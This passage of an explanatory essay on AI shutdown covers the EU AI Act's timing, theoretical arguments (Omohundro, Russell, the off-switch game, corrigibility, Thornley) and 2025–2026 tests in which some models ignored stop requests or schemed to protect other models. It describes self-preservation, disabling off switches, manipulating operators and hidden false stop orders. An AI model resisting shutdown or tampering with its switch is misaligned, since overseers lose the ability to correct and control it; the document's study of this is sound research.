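The rule covers only high-risk systems, and it does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The sensitive areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and the original date for systems in these areas was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and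 Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance, which had made the rules more of a burden than expected.

The rule depends mostly on how a system is used, so it would generally cover the office chatbot if it ranked job applicants but not if it drafted letters. In either case, the button would stop only that employer's system. A model in a company's data centre would go on serving everyone else, and other copies of a downloaded model would be unaffected. The rule also leaves people to decide when to press the button. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require suppliers of software that ranks job applicants to include one.

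## Whether an AI would let itself be switched off

The last of the four claims behind the unplugging argument is that the AI would not stop people from using the switch. But a system that plans ahead can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death or want to live.

In a 2008 paper, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why an AI might resist being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces his argument to the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to unplugging. Omohundro wrote that roboticists often tell nervous onlookers they can always unplug a robot. But the chess robot wins no games in a future where someone unplugs it, he argued, so planning for chess includes planning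 to prevent that.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. He summarizes the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing a task and none for failing to finish. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off first, and it loses 1 point if it disables the switch. It can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 points if it disables it. A system that simply picks the higher number will disable the switch, whether the task is fetching coffee or curing a disease.

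This result assumes that the system plans ahead, knows about the switch, can affect it, and gives no value to obeying. Many AI systems don't meet these assumptions. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) points out that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down and could not prevent it anyway. But companies now build agents that browse the web and run code, which makes planning, knowledge and access more common. The assumption most worth arguing about is therefore that the system gives no value to obeying.

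### A robot that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues started from Turing's remark about turning off the power and asked when a robot would have a reason to allow it. In their model, the robot aims to do what is valuable to a person but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

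Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, letting the person decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, switching off has a value of 0, and deferring to the person has an expected value of 6, because the person switches the robot off whenever U is −10. The robot does better by leaving its off switch working, because a person who reaches for it gives the robot information about what is valuable.

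People make mistakes, though. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This beats acting only when e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot inclined to act should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should not defer to anyone who errs more than 5% of the time, and one that is certain U is +10 gains nothing by deferring to anyone.

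People would sometimes want a robot not to let itself be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot's incentive to defer weakens as it becomes more confident about what people value, whether or not that confidence is justified. The robot may also have other ways to learn what people value. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves recognised that such a robot might do better to disable the switch before learning and deciding. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the person and the AI may each know things that the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less often.

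Carey (2017) made a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that the robot must be uncertain about the right things. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot counts the disastrous outcome as a gain of 54. A robot with this error is still unsure what the person values, but it thinks the risky action is better either way, so no instruction can change its choice, including an added shutdown command. The error leads to disaster in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could ever gain from the robot.

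In Carey's example, a cruder design gives better results. If the programmers make the robot obey the shutdown command whatever it calculates, the person can get an average value of 0.9. The improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Even so, Carey thought it better to rely on one small, carefully checked piece of code than on every belief in the system being right. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, so a switch that depends on an error-free design offers little protection.

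### Rewarding a machine for stopping

An AI system is called corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must keep itself correctable as it changes, and build only systems that are correctable too.

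An obvious way to meet the first requirement is to give the system points for shutting down. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the task is worth 10 points, the system loses 1 point for causing a shutdown, just as it does for preventing one. If shutdown is worth 2 points, the system still does best by disabling the switch. If shutdown is worth 8, it does best by leaving the switch alone. But if shutdown is worth 15, leaving the switch alone earns 11 points on average, while making sure that somebody presses it earns 14.

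Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this. A system can have an incentive to prevent its shutdown if the reward for shutdown is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high. The second case can also be dangerous, because a system that cannot press its own shutdown button might do something alarming to get its programmers to press it.

The reward could be set somewhere in between, but there is little room for error. In the example, there is some room only because the system loses 1 point by interfering. Otherwise, only a reward of exactly 10 would work. Carey showed that even a reward that exactly makes up for shutting down can fail if the system gains slightly by avoiding the button, perhaps because it has another use for the button's parts.

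In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI whose goal is to be shut down and keeping the shutdown button out of its reach. If the AI became capable enough to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire. They accept that an AI that can't reach the button might threaten people to get them to press it, and they treat this as a major challenge for the idea.

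Thornley's three theorems apply to a wider class of systems than the theorems of Soares and colleagues. Roughly, systems that discriminate well enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer one state of the shutdown button to the other and act on that preference. The more patient a system is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. Patience is useful in a system that carries out long projects, so the theorems suggest a trade-off between usefulness and being easy to shut down.

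His solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train systems to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A coffee robot trained this way might prefer delivering the coffee in a ten-minute run over spilling it in a run of the same length. But it would have no preference between a ten-minute run in which it delivers the coffee and a five-minute run in which it doesn't, so it would have no reason to give anything up for the extra five minutes.

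The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this training can make agents less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which researchers trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long games. He argues that they would keep doing so however many more coins the long game offered, although extra time is often worth having. The researchers acknowledged this. Thornley's own paper gives a reason to take the objection seriously, which is that developers might choose to build systems that are useful but hard to shut down. They are more likely to do that if the safer kind performs much worse.

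Researchers also disagree about whether the gaps in a system's preferences would last. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a system with such gaps will tend to fill them in, by committing itself in advance or modifying itself. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends Thornley against a related charge, that such a system would choose plans plainly worse than others available to it. This dispute is about idealised agents, and no one has yet shown that the training works on a system as capable as today's leading models.

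### Reasons to expect compliance

Sceptics doubt that these idealised agents are a good guide to real AI. A chess robot with one fixed goal is easy to reason about, but a language model learns from enormous amounts of text and then from feedback on many kinds of task. It may not pursue any goal consistently enough for the calculation about the switch to apply. Thorstad points out that even if it has goals, they may include respecting what people want. Self-preservation can then conflict with some of its goals even if it helps with another.

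Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares even moderately about people's wishes might behave similarly, especially if someone tells it urgently that it is about to cause a catastrophe. Thornley argues that it may be hard to build an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad accepts this for the sake of argument, but writes that his dog sometimes disobeys him too and still would not eat him. He thinks an AI that sometimes disobeys is a long way from one that ignores such a warning.

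There are also mathematical arguments that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains one by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. A system that is shut down stays shut down, which rules out every other outcome, and under most goals at least one of those outcomes is better. But training does not pick goals at random, and AI models apply what they have learned to new cases. Similarly, Thorstad observes, someone who has learned not to steal ordinary snakes will probably not steal an albino one either. And a system that avoids shutdown need not take power from people, unless it treats that as necessary for staying on.

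Developers can also train for compliance directly. *The Veto Variable* describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. In the numerical example, such training would change the assumption that obeying has no value. This seems to be the most promising reply to Omohundro, and experiments could partly settle whether it works.

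### What tests of current models show

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that some leading models had resisted being shut down in the middle of a task, sometimes even after being told to allow it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The model complied at once in 84% of 1,000 trials when the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, it complied every time, even if told that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied in every trial with the clearer instructions. The team concluded that the models had failed to comply because the original instructions left their order of priority unclear, and that the test was poor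 evidence of a drive to survive. The team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive and also thought the models were mostly trying to finish their tasks. But they said that very similar wording had not eliminated the behaviour in every model they tested. One of the researchers added that ambiguity could not explain why resistance sometimes increased when they moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the developer's prompt, which normally takes priority over the user's. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than their own.

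The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest. Omohundro's argument does not depend on a survival drive, and a model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems behaves much like the coffee robot. But the Google DeepMind results also show that these models, unlike the coffee robot, give obedience a lot of weight. A commenter on the team's post accepted this but still worried, because developers cannot explicitly forbid every unwanted action that might help with a task.

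The largest recent test is more reassuring, with some exceptions. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software work and tested how seven models responded. They ran 63,000 trials, in which the models could check that each request came from the authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of standard programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions taken from real developers' work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%. It is an open-weight model, so outsiders would have particular trouble reaching every copy of it.

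Many failures to stop looked like misplaced diligence. One message told the agent that it had used 95% of its budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) and must stop immediately. The model Kimi K3 replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Other models suspected that the request was fake. That can be sensible, since someone might hide a false stop order in a file that an agent reads. The researchers also tested this, without the identity check. The table gives results from the set of tasks with the highest failure rate.

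| Model | Did not stop, with identity check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

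Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unverified requests but none of those it could check, so its refusals look more like caution than resistance. Gemini stopped for nearly everyone, which makes it easy to switch off but also to sabotage. Caution does not explain every failure, because about 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

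Results also depend on the situation researchers create. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work by a Google DeepMind team in which scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing how important the goal was. The team found that businesses almost never use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models sometimes tried to protect other models from shutdown. One of the researchers, Dawn Song, told Fortune that their prompts had not stressed goals at all.

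A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The judges easily identified the standard programming tasks as tests, but found the developers' sessions about as realistic as genuine ones. This makes it less likely that the 1.4% figure merely reflects models behaving well because they recognised a test, although the judges were not the models under test.

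These tests are good evidence about whether a deployed agent doing software work will stop when someone asks, but weaker evidence about whether people could stop it if it refused. An operator can usually end the program or cut the power even if the model answers "not yet". The more serious danger is a system that has already tampered with the switch, or persuaded its operators that they have no reason to use it. Biyani and colleagues did not test for either, and they point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model that had picked up a harmful goal in training might be less willing to stop.
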